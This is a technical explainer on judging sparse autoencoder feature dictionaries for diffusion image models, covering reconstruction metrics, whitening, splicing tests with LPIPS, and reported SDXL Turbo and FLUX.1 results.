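# How to judge sparse feature dictionaries for diffusion models by their effects on generated images

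## What is a feature dictionary for a diffusion model, and what could make it good?

A text-to-image diffusion model uses neural networks to turn random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. As it runs, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't read directly. A feature dictionary is a learned set of several thousand directions, called features, that approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that individual features stand for things a person can name, such as a tiger's stripes, and that adding or removing one changes the picture accordingly. The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that became popular through work on language models.

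### From noise to picture

The central part of a diffusion model is the denoiser, a single network that runs repeatedly. To train it, developers take an image x, mix in Gaussian noise ε at a randomly chosen level t, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well:

zₜ = αₜx + σₜε

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of image and noise, c is the prompt, and ε̂ is the denoiser's prediction. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise, a sampling rule subtracts it to get a rough guess at the clean picture, (zₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ, and the process moves to a slightly less noisy point. Experiments on Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open model, often use 50 steps. SDXL Turbo, trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, needs one to four. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung,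 Poduval and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each layer has a trajectory of activations, because it produces new ones at every step. The image's coarse structure settles in the early steps and its detail in the later ones.

Most of these models denoise a compressed grid, called the latent, rather than pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) took this approach and used a separate image decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels in one pass. In a typical case described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a 256×256 image becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers per cell, or 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. Nearly all large image and video generators now work this way, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

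The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns it into a sequence of vectors. In many models, layers of cross-attention then add to each image position a weighted mix of those vectors. This alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, developers blank out the prompt in a random share of examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. During generation the denoiser runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions. In the notation of Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the combination is

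ε̃ = w · ε̂(with prompt) + (1 − w) · ε̂(without prompt)

If the pass with the prompt predicts 0.5 for a component and the pass without it predicts 0.3, guidance with w = 7 gives 0.3 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.7. Setting w = 1 switches guidance off. Ho and Salimans write the two weights as 1 + w and −w, so their w = 6 is w = 7 here. Raising w improves the match with the text, but Saharia and colleagues found that it also produces oversaturated, unnatural pictures.

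Guidance matters for dictionaries because the two passes have separate activations. If an intervention shifts both predictions equally, the guided prediction shifts by the same amount, but if it shifts only the prompted prediction, the formula multiplies the shift by w. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports an example with a "tiger texture" feature in SDXL, a model that uses guidance. Adding the feature to both passes produced no tiger texture, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked, and also subtracting it from the other pass worked best.

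### Where a dictionary attaches

Denoisers come in two main designs. A U-Net shrinks its grid in stages, processes the coarsest version, and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the shrinking and enlarging halves. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model treats pieces of words. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) showed that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about space were not crucial to good images, and transformers have since replaced U-Nets in advanced models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). Much of the evidence about dictionaries still comes from U-Nets, mainly Stable Diffusion and SDXL Turbo. Newer work covers transformers, including *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko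 and colleagues, 2025), which studied the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1.

In both designs, a layer's activations form a feature map, a grid with one vector per image position. A common case in this literature is a 16×16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method for removing unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion, used maps of this shape. For a 512×512 image, each of the 256 vectors corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels, but it also contains information from the rest of the image because attention layers have already mixed it in. The SAE treats every vector as a separate training example and ignores its position in the grid. One map therefore supplies 256 examples, and the 1.5 million prompts that Surkov and colleagues ran gave them 384 million vectors for each block they studied.

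A block, here, is a group of layers whose output the network adds to its input:

output = input + update

The residual stream is the running sum that passes from block to block. A dictionary can describe either the update, which is what one block adds, or the sum so far. Surkov and colleagues chose the update, as did Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) for Stable Diffusion in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. Shabalin and colleagues chose the sum. They did most of their work on layer 18 of the fast version of FLUX.1, where Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE. At that layer, the Surkov dictionary describes the output minus the input, while the Shabalin dictionary describes the output itself.

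Capturing 70 per cent of the variance in a block's update is not equivalent to capturing 70 per cent of the variance in a transformer's running sum, so the two scores should not be compared directly. If a poor copy replaces an update, later blocks still receive everything that earlier blocks added, but if it replaces the running sum, they receive only the copy.

Researchers also have to choose which denoising steps to train on. Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step generations, Cywiński and Deja pooled activations from all 50 steps, and Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for an early, a middle and a late step. Tinaz and colleagues also trained separate SAEs for the two guidance passes. Cywiński and Deja trained only on the prompted pass, though their SAE has to reconstruct activations from both passes when it runs inside the model.

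### The sparse autoencoder

Let h be one activation vector. An SAE has an encoder, which turns h into a list of coefficients s, and a decoder, which turns s back into an approximation h′:

s = ReLU(TopK(E(h − b) + a))

h′ = Ds + b

E and D are matrices, a and b are offset vectors, and all four are learned during training. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative ones to zero, so at most k features are active. In Surkov and colleagues' first working SAEs, h had 1,280 entries, s had 5,120, and k was 10.

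As a small example, suppose activations have two numbers instead of 1,280, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b = (1, 1), let a be zero, and let the encoder score each feature by its dot product with h − b. For h = (4, 5.5), h − b is (3, 4.5), and the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the third feature. The decoder returns h′ = 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4.24, 5.32). The error term is h − h′ = (−0.24, 0.18), and its squared length is 0.09.

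With k = 2, this particular SAE would do much worse. It would also add 4.5 × (0, 1), giving (4.24, 9.82). The second and third features overlap, so the encoder counts the same content twice. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to avoid this.

The training loss is mostly the squared error ‖h − h′‖², averaged over many activations. Surkov and colleagues add a small auxiliary term for dead features, which they define as those that have stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. This term measures the error of a reconstruction built only from dead features, so that training keeps adjusting them.

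Two variants enforce sparsity differently. An L1 SAE drops the TopK rule and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

The L1 penalty is a substitute for the number of non-zero coefficients, which training cannot minimise efficiently. It controls that number only indirectly, through λ, and also shrinks the coefficients that remain. Tinaz and colleagues preferred TopK because it sets the sparsity level exactly and doesn't need the extra tricks that keep L1 training stable. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest coefficients across a batch of B vectors, so the number can vary from one vector to another. With k = 10, a crowded part of a scene might use 25 features and a patch of blank wall two. Cywiński and Deja train with BatchTopK and return to a fixed k for each vector when generating.

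### Four meanings of "good"

The simplest requirement is accurate reconstruction, meaning that h′ should be close to h. Researchers usually report explained variance (EV), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. EV takes little computation and doesn't require generating new images. Because the SAE's training optimises something close to EV, it is a better check on whether training worked than on whether the dictionary is useful.

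A stricter criterion is that the images stay the same under splicing, which means replacing h with h′ while the model generates. This criterion can disagree with EV because EV depends only on the length of the error, while the effect on the image also depends on its direction. In the toy case, an error of (0.18, 0.24) would have the same squared length of 0.09, but it might affect the rest of the network quite differently. With k = 10 and 5,120 features, Surkov and colleagues' SAE for the block down.2.1 captured 73.7 per cent of the variance, and their SAE for up.0.1 captured 67.1 per cent. Yet splicing in the down.2.1 SAE changed the images more, by 0.258 against 0.145 on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference between two images. This is probably because down.2.1 seems to settle the composition of the scene, while up.0.1 fills in colour and texture, and an early mistake about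 composition can move everything in the frame.

A dictionary can pass both of these tests and still explain nothing. Suppose its features are the 1,280 coordinate axes and their negatives. It reconstructs every vector perfectly and leaves every image unchanged, but about 1,280 features fire at every position. A good dictionary should therefore also be sparse and well used, with few features firing per vector and few that never fire or fire on nearly everything. Sparsity trades off against accuracy, and Surkov and colleagues found that EV rose with every increase in k. Choosing by EV alone can also mean picking a dictionary in which almost all features go unused. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers. One reached an EV of 0.9997, although only 1.5 per cent of its features fired in the last 256,000 training vectors before the chosen checkpoint.

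Many people who train these dictionaries care most about control, meaning that features have predictable effects. For example, adding the direction for "wooden" to a table should make the table wooden without changing the wall behind it. A feature can look interpretable and still have unpredictable effects. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime-style feature that worked on the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person".

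Control also depends less on reconstruction than one might expect. Surkov et al. and Tinaz et al. add a feature's direction to the real activation to keep the SAE's reconstruction error out of the image, so a dictionary that fails a splicing test could still steer well. Good steering is also weak evidence that the dictionary has captured most of what a layer does, because the steering may rely on only a handful of features.

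### Why finished images have no next-token loss

For language models, the loss on real text is a convenient measure of how a spliced dictionary affects behaviour. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If splicing lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The test takes one pass through the network, has a known right answer, and uses the same quantity that developers minimised in training.

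The closest equivalent is the diffusion loss, the squared error in predicting added noise. One can add noise to an existing image, splice the dictionary's reconstruction into the denoiser, and measure how much worse its prediction gets. The comparison is justified because, as Ho and Salimans note, this loss is proportional to a bound on the log-likelihood of the data when noise levels are suitably weighted. But it tests only single steps on existing images. Generating an image may take 50 steps, each working on the result of the one before, so a spliced model soon receives inputs that the original model would never have produced.

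There is no single correct finished image either, since countless images satisfy "a dog playing with a ball". The ordinary sampling procedure also does not compute a probability for the image it returns. Even if it did, that probability would be a questionable measure of image quality. Rombach and colleagues point out that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, and likelihood depends on those bits too.

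Researchers use substitute measures. LPIPS compares the spliced image with the one the untouched model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images, and CLIP score measures how well an image fits its text. A spliced image can differ from the untouched model's image without being worse. If splicing turns a brown dog into an equally convincing black one, LPIPS registers the difference, but FID may hardly change, and the CLIP score for "a dog playing with a ball" may stay the same.

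## What does reconstruction error tell us?

Reconstruction error takes less compute to measure than LPIPS, FID or CLIP score, but researchers calculate it in several ways, and the same dictionary can score very differently depending on the method.

### The basic formulas

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared length of the error term, averaged over many activations:

MSE = mean of ‖h − h′‖²

Some papers also divide by the number of entries in h. An MSE is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and its reconstruction were ten times larger, the MSE would be a hundred times larger. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this. It divides the MSE by the error of a very simple guess, the average activation h̄:

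FVU = mean of ‖h − h′‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

EV = 1 − FVU

An FVU of 0.2 is an explained variance (EV) of 80 per cent. If the reconstruction is worse than always guessing h̄, FVU is above 1 and EV is negative.

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between h and h′:

cosine similarity = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 whenever the activation and its reconstruction point the same way, so a reconstruction of half the right length gets a perfect score. It also changes little among good reconstructions. *CASL* (He, Xiong et al., 2026) trained SAEs on U-Net activations, with dictionaries from 16 to 512 times as large as the activation vector. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, MSE fell by a factor of 17, from 0.0927 to 0.0056, but cosine similarity rose only from 0.965 to 0.998.

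Cosine similarity can be high even when a dictionary has learned nothing about individual inputs. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that in some networks, a few channels (entries of the activation vector) hold large values that barely change between inputs. In these networks, a dictionary that reconstructs every input as the average activation gets nearly the right direction each time, but its EV is zero.

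### Three versions of "variance explained"

Shabalin and colleagues use FVU to train one of their two kinds of dictionary, but the "variance explained" in their main comparison is a different quantity. For each channel, they take the squared correlation between the real and reconstructed values:

r² = (covariance of h and h′)² / (variance of h × variance of h′)

The squared correlation, r², is calculated for each channel before the channels are combined. It measures how well a straight line, with any slope and intercept, could predict the real values from the reconstructed ones. r² is therefore still 1 if every reconstructed value in a channel is twice as far from the average as it should be, or if every value has the wrong sign. Scaling errors lower r² only when they vary from one activation to another.

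Xu and colleagues use a third formula, which pools all the numbers from all channels before taking a variance:

pooled EV = 1 − variance of all entries of (h − h′) / variance of all entries of h

This counts fixed differences between channels as variance to explain. Suppose activations have two independent channels, each with variance 1, and the channel averages are 10 and −10. The variance of the pooled numbers is 101. A dictionary that always returns (10, −10) leaves an error variance of 1, so its pooled EV is 99 per cent. Here is how the three formulas treat several reconstructions of these activations:

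| Reconstruction | EV | Squared correlation | Pooled EV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the channel averages | 0% | undefined | 99% |
| Deviations from average halved | 75% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Deviations from average doubled | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Every entry too high by 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Large channel offsets might help explain some of the highest scores that Xu and colleagues report, such as the score of 0.9997 for a dictionary that hardly used its features.

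SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tend to return vectors that are too short, and a score that ignores scaling can't detect this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 small, a language model, reconstructions from ordinary L1 SAEs had 91 to 98 per cent of the original length, depending on the layer and excluding the first token. This may do little harm if the next layer rescales its input anyway. But if the reconstruction replaces the running sum, the shortening also reduces the contribution of earlier blocks relative to what later blocks add.

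### How normalisation changes the target

Researchers often normalise activations before training an SAE, and this can change which errors training penalises. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variances 99 and 1, and a dictionary reconstructs the first perfectly but always returns the average for the second. Its EV is 99 per cent. Whitening rotates activations onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and divides each component by its standard deviation. After whitening, both directions have variance 1, so the same dictionary's EV is 50 per cent.

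More generally, write e = h − h′ for the error term. If A is the matrix that transforms the inputs, the squared error after the transformation is

‖Ah − Ah′‖² = eᵀ(AᵀA)e

Training on transformed activations is equivalent to training on the original ones with different weights on the errors. Yeung and colleagues prove this for a transformation that removes whatever a linear model can predict from the previous denoising step. They compared an SAE trained with this transformation to one trained without it, and each did better on the error it was trained to minimise. The SAE trained with the transformation explained 47 per cent of the variance of the raw activations, and the other explained 58 per cent. For the part that the previous step did not predict, the figures were 31 and 18 per cent.

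The effect of whitening depends on whether the loss is computed before or after the whitening is reversed. Shabalin and colleagues whitened FLUX.1 activations and computed the loss in the whitened space. They did this because a few dozen directions held most of the variance, and almost all features died without some normalisation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, also whitened the inputs but reversed the whitening before computing the loss, so training still penalised errors at their original size. Average explained variance still fell from 0.813 to 0.772 in their L1 SAEs for language models. The features became more useful by another measure, as the accuracy of classifiers limited to one feature rose from 75.7 to 81.2 per cent.

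Dividing every activation by the same constant, one of the options Xu and colleagues tried, doesn't change EV because it shrinks the error and the variance by the same factor. Their LayerNorm option rescales each vector to the same length, so proportionally equal errors count equally whether the original vector was short or long.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much a single direction can distort EV. Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, yet missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the largest principal component. If that component holds a share w of the variance, and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then nearly all the error lies elsewhere:

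FVU outside the component ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

The problem also occurs in DINOv2, a vision network that analyses images rather than generating them. One component held 96.2 per cent of the variance. Total FVU was 0.013, but FVU outside that component was 0.343, about 26 times as high. In the Qwen dictionaries, whitening cut the error outside the largest component by 39 per cent but raised total error to 2.4 times its previous value.

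Delisle and Tan did not study diffusion models. But the variance in FLUX.1 is also concentrated in a few directions, so it would be sensible to report explained variance both with and without the largest components.

### Why a small error can have a large effect

So far, none of these scores has involved the rest of the network. Let f(h) be what the later layers compute from the activation, such as the denoiser's noise prediction. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f, whose entries measure how strongly each output responds to a small change in each entry of h. For small errors, to first order,

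f(h) − f(h′) ≈ Je

Let Σ be the average of eeᵀ, known as the second moment of the error. If J is the same for all inputs, the average squared error in the output is

mean of ‖Je‖² = tr(JΣJᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The MSE of the activations is tr(Σ), without J. The two are proportional for every possible error only if the network is equally sensitive in all directions. In a real denoiser, J also changes with the image, the prompt and the noise level, so one has to average over those too.

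Take the two directions with variances 99 and 1 again, and suppose the rest of the network multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Variance scales with the square of the multiplier:

- The first direction contributes 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 to the output variance.
- The second contributes 1 × 100 = 100.

A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction has an EV of 99 per cent but preserves only about 1 per cent of the output variance (0.99 out of 100.99). One that reconstructs only the second has an EV of 1 per cent but preserves 99 per cent of the output variance.

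To first order, MSE still limits the output error, which cannot exceed the MSE times the square of the network's largest multiplier and so approaches zero as the MSE does. But in the example that square is 100, and the dictionary with 99 per cent EV produces an output error of exactly 100 times its MSE. Real dictionaries leave enough reconstruction error for its direction to matter.

Braun and colleagues found a real case of high variance and low sensitivity in GPT-2 small. They took the direction with the most variance in the activations just before layer 10 and replaced each activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text, at every position except the first. The model's predictions barely changed, and the effect was smaller than for any of the next 29 principal components. An SAE trained on MSE still reconstructed this direction faithfully, and 593 of its features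 lay in a cluster pointing partly away from it. An SAE trained mainly to preserve the model's predictions had only two features there.

The same study compared whole dictionaries. An SAE trained purely to preserve predictions and an MSE-trained SAE both raised the next-token loss by about 0.14, but the first needed an average of 27.5 active features and the second 69.4. The first did this even though it reconstructed the activations much less accurately. This is strong evidence that MSE training devotes some features to variation that GPT-2 hardly uses. How much of this carries over to denoisers needs to be tested, and it probably varies by layer.

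Some high-variance directions matter, though, so we cannot judge a direction's importance by its variance alone. Delisle and Tan removed the largest component before training their SAEs but added it back before passing the reconstruction to the model, because language models use it to control attention.

### A better reconstruction on FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues compared two ways of building a dictionary for FLUX.1. One was the TopK SAE. The other was Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), whose features are stored activations rather than learned directions. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to SAEs for language models. It builds a dictionary as follows:

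1. Take a training activation and reconstruct it from the current dictionary.
2. If the error is above a chosen threshold, rescale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
3. Repeat with the next activation. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

ITDA has no trained encoder. Instead, Leask and colleagues use matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. This avoids the double counting in the previous section's toy example. In that example, matching pursuit would start with the same feature as the SAE, (0.6, 0.8), leaving an error of (−0.24, 0.18). It would then choose (1, 0) with a coefficient of −0.24, reducing the squared error from 0.09 to 0.03. The FLUX.1 study used gradient pursuit, a related method.

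At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed layer 18 of FLUX.1 better than the SAEs did. The comparison measured variance explained as a squared correlation, which does not count consistent scaling errors. The SAEs were also trained on whitened activations, while the ITDA inputs were normalised but not rotated onto principal components.

The advantage did not extend to interpretability scores, which were similar for ITDA and SAE features and generally higher than those for individual neurons. Shabalin and colleagues obtained the scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that reads both images and text. They showed it the images on which a feature fired most strongly, with the active areas painted blue. Gemini described the common pattern, then judged whether individual images matched its description.

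The researchers also inspected the features and saw a difference that the scores did not reflect. ITDA features usually picked out general attributes such as colours, textures and regions of the image. SAE features more often picked out concrete objects such as hats and faces, and covered more of the relevant pixels. Someone who wants to edit a hat might reasonably prefer the SAE despite its worse reconstruction. However, the inspection was informal, and the study did not compare images generated with each dictionary spliced in.

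ITDA's lead may not be general. Leask and colleagues found that, in language models, ITDA did worse than TopK SAEs on Pythia and much worse than the available SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They measured next-token loss after splicing, not variance explained. They also used SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, compared with 30 million for the FLUX.1 SAEs. The reversal could therefore come from the models, the amount of training or the measure.

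### When reconstruction error is still useful

The best argument for reconstruction error is that it takes little compute to measure. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs for 100,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 10,000, about 1,500 in all. For each SAE, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest MSE on held-out activations. Generating a set of images for every checkpoint would have taken far more compute, and differences between neighbouring checkpoints might have been too small to see in the images. They also used MSE to tune the sparsity settings in short trial runs, considering only settings with an average L0 between 64 and 100.

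Reconstruction error is most useful for comparing dictionaries for the same layer, with the same L0, test activations and error formula. Most of the problems above then affect every candidate, though not always equally. If one SAE has an EV of 60 per cent and another has 75 per cent under these conditions, the second is the better one to try first in a splicing test.

MSE is less helpful for choosing the size of a dictionary. In the experiments by He and colleagues, every increase in size lowered MSE, so selecting by MSE alone would always have meant using the largest dictionary. They settled on a dictionary 128 times the activation size to balance performance and efficiency.

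Equal sparsity can also be hard to maintain. Xu and colleagues tuned their SAEs towards a common range, but the finished SAEs still differed. TopK SAEs had an L0 of exactly 64, L1 SAEs ranged from 56 to 121, and SAEs with a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) ranged from 51 to 226. A JumpReLU SAE may therefore have a higher EV than a TopK SAE only because it uses three times as many features.

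## How much do images change when reconstructions replace the real activations?

Reconstruction error stops at the layer where researchers measure it. A splicing test shows what the rest of the network does with that error.

### How the test works

1. Choose a prompt and a random seed. The seed fixes the starting noise, along with any noise that the sampler adds later.
2. Generate an image with the untouched model.
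3. Generate it again with the same prompt, seed and settings. This time, encode and decode the chosen block's activation vector at every position, and pass on the reconstruction instead of the real vector. If the model uses guidance, do this in both passes.
4. Measure the difference between the two images.
5. Repeat with many prompts and average the results.

Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any change in the image comes from the error term.

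Surkov and colleagues ran this test on SDXL Turbo with 100 random prompts from LAION-COCO, a large set of machine-written image captions. They spliced one block at a time, replacing only its update. Each image took a single denoising step, so errors could not build up across steps. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so there was only one pass to splice.

### Measuring the difference between two images

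The simplest measures compare pixels. Surkov and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in red, green and blue. If a pixel changes from (200, 150, 100) to (190, 160, 105), the distance is 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. The maximum is 3 × 255 = 765. They report the mean and the median over all pixels. A small area that changes a lot affects the median less than the mean.

Pixel distance can overstate how different two images look when something moves. If a striped shirt shifts slightly to the left, many of its pixels switch between dark and light, so the distance is large even though a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

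Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in 2018 to match human judgement more closely. It passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, and compares that network's activations instead of the pixels. At several layers, it rescales the activation vector at each position to length 1, takes the squared difference in every channel, and multiplies it by a learned weight:

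LPIPS = sum over layers of [mean over positions of Σ w_c (y_c − y′_c)²]

Here y and y′ are the rescaled activations for the two images, c is the channel, and each layer has its own weights w. The weights come from an experiment in which people saw an image patch and two distorted copies and picked the copy that looked closer to the original.

Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, and higher scores mean a bigger difference. The scale has no natural unit, and scores depend on the image size and the classification network used, so comparing LPIPS values from different papers is risky.

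### Why splicing an update is gentler

Splicing a block's update leaves intact everything that earlier blocks added, while splicing the running sum does not, so the same EV can leave a much larger error in the running sum. Suppose that the running sum entering a block has variance 9, the block's update has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The running sum leaving the block then has variance 10. A dictionary for the update with an EV of 70 per cent leaves an error with variance 0.3. A dictionary for the running sum with the same EV leaves an error with variance 3, and would need an EV of 97 per cent to reduce it to 0.3.

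The worst case also differs between the update and the running sum. A dictionary that always returned zeros for the update would switch off only one block. If it returned zeros for the running sum, it would erase the work of all earlier blocks, except for information carried by the shortcuts between the two halves of a U-Net or by the separate stream of text activations in the first part of FLUX.1.

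A low LPIPS is therefore easier to achieve with a dictionary for updates than with one for the running sum. Splicing scores for the running-sum dictionaries that Shabalin and colleagues trained on FLUX.1 would not be directly comparable with those for SDXL Turbo. Splicing those dictionaries would also require reversing the whitening first, as Shabalin and colleagues do whenever they use a reconstruction inside the model.

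### Results for four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues tested dictionaries with 640 and 5,120 features, with k set to 5, 10 or 20. Each cell below gives EV and then LPIPS:

| k | Features | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% / 0.338 | 43.4% / 0.203 | 44.8% / 0.228 | 50.3% / 0.207 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% / 0.304 | 50.8% / 0.185 | 57.2% / 0.197 | 59.5% / 0.178 |
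| 10 | 640 | 62.8% / 0.289 | 51.5% / 0.177 | 52.5% / 0.191 | 58.7% / 0.164 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% / 0.258 | 58.8% / 0.163 | 64.2% / 0.162 | 67.1% / 0.145 |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% / 0.229 | 60.0% / 0.146 | 60.9% / 0.150 | 66.7% / 0.120 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% / 0.219 | 66.5% / 0.133 | 70.6% / 0.130 | 74.2% / 0.110 |

Within a block, EV and LPIPS agree when only one setting changes. Every increase in k or dictionary size raised EV and lowered LPIPS.

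EV and LPIPS disagree when comparing blocks. In all six settings, down.2.1 had the highest EV of the four blocks but also the highest LPIPS, meaning that its reconstructions changed the images most. With k = 10 and 5,120 features, its EV was 73.7 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for mid.0, but its LPIPS was 0.258, against 0.163. Even the best dictionary for down.2.1, with an EV of 78.8 per cent, changed images more than the worst dictionary for mid.0, with an EV of 43.4 per cent.

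There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that the rest of the network is more sensitive to errors in down.2.1, which seems to determine the image's composition. When Surkov and colleagues switched this block off, the framing and the objects' size and orientation changed. Switching off mid.0 had subtler effects that they found difficult to describe.

The other explanation is that down.2.1 may make larger updates. EV is a proportion, so missing 26 per cent of a large update could be a bigger error than missing 41 per cent of a small one. In another experiment, they strengthened or weakened individual features in proportion to how strongly each was already firing. Pixels changed about two to five times as much for down.2.1 as for mid.0, which could come from greater sensitivity or from larger activations. Publishing the average length of each block's update would help to distinguish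 between these explanations.

The effect also varies by layer in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over repeated steps. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs into two such models and measured how much the loss changed. Very sparse SAEs tended to raise the loss more in deeper layers. But deeper layers also needed more active features to reach the same EV, so greater sensitivity may not fully explain the difference there either.

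With k = 10 and 5,120 features, mid.0 had a higher mean pixel distance than up.0.1 (44.0 against 39.8) but a lower median (21.7 against 24.8). Perhaps errors in up.0.1, which seems to handle colour and texture, change most pixels a little, while errors in mid.0 leave most pixels nearly unchanged and change some areas a lot.

### A reversal within the same block

Two dictionaries for the same block can also rank differently by EV and LPIPS. For down.2.1, the dictionary with k = 20 and 640 features had a lower EV than the one with k = 10 and 5,120 features (69.9 against 73.7 per cent), but it changed the images less (LPIPS of 0.229 against 0.258). The same happened in up.0.0 and up.0.1. In mid.0, the k = 20 dictionary both had the higher EV and changed the images less. Comparing k = 10 and 640 features with k = 5 and 5,120 features gives the same pattern, again in every block except mid.0.

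The pattern is clearer if one starts from k = 10 and 640 features in down.2.1 and changes one setting:

- Making the dictionary eight times as large raises EV by 10.9 percentage points and lowers LPIPS by 0.031.
- Doubling k raises EV by only 7.1 points but lowers LPIPS by 0.060.

In all four blocks, doubling k from either 5 or 10 lowered LPIPS more than making the dictionary eight times as large.

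Each comparison is within a single block, so differences between blocks cannot explain this, and the two dictionaries must make different kinds of error. A large dictionary with a small k may match the strongest patterns well but have no features left for weaker ones that also affect the image. Its errors may also be more alike at neighbouring positions, so that later layers cannot average them out. Averages over 100 prompts can't settle this, but someone with the dictionaries could test both hypotheses by measuring the direction of the errors and their similarity across positions.

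A researcher with a fixed memory budget, or a fixed limit on L0, could therefore make the wrong trade-off by looking only at EV. The smaller dictionary isn't necessarily better overall, since it uses twice as many features at each position.

The results also have no margins of error, so we can't tell whether tiny gaps, such as 0.163 against 0.162, are real. They stop at k = 20, while Surkov and colleagues used dictionaries with k = 160 in their image-editing benchmark.

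### Is an LPIPS of 0.258 large?

Surkov and colleagues describe the changes from splicing as minor and the LPIPS scores as fairly low. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether the changes are minor.

*Beyond Fixed Formulas* (2026), a study of ways to speed up image generation, gives a rough sense of scale. It compared shortened runs of FLUX.1-dev with full 50-step runs. Halving the number of steps gave an LPIPS of 0.311, and DBCache, which reuses activations from earlier steps instead of recomputing them, gave 0.226. Compared with these figures, an LPIPS of 0.258 from splicing a single block doesn't look especially small, though the models differ and the LPIPS settings may differ too.

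A better approach is to damage the same block in other ways and see how much the images change. Zero ablation sets the block's update to zero. Mean ablation replaces the update with its average over many images, which keeps any constant part that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation has an EV of exactly zero on the data used to compute the average, so a useful dictionary's reconstructions should change the images much less than mean ablation does.

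Another test adds a random vector of the same length as the dictionary's error to the real activation, then compares how much each error changes the image. If the dictionary's error changes the image less, most of it probably lies in directions that the denoiser hardly uses. If it changes the image more, the dictionary is worse than its EV suggests.

Comparing the images is worthwhile because errors that reduce a denoiser's accuracy equally can affect the final images differently. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) showed this with whole denoisers, in models closely related to diffusion models. It disturbed a denoiser's output with several patterns, each scaled to reduce PSNR, a standard accuracy measure based on squared error, by 10 per cent. A fine checkerboard pattern made no significant difference to the final images, because the model corrected it in later steps. Another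 disturbance left visible noise and sharply raised FID.

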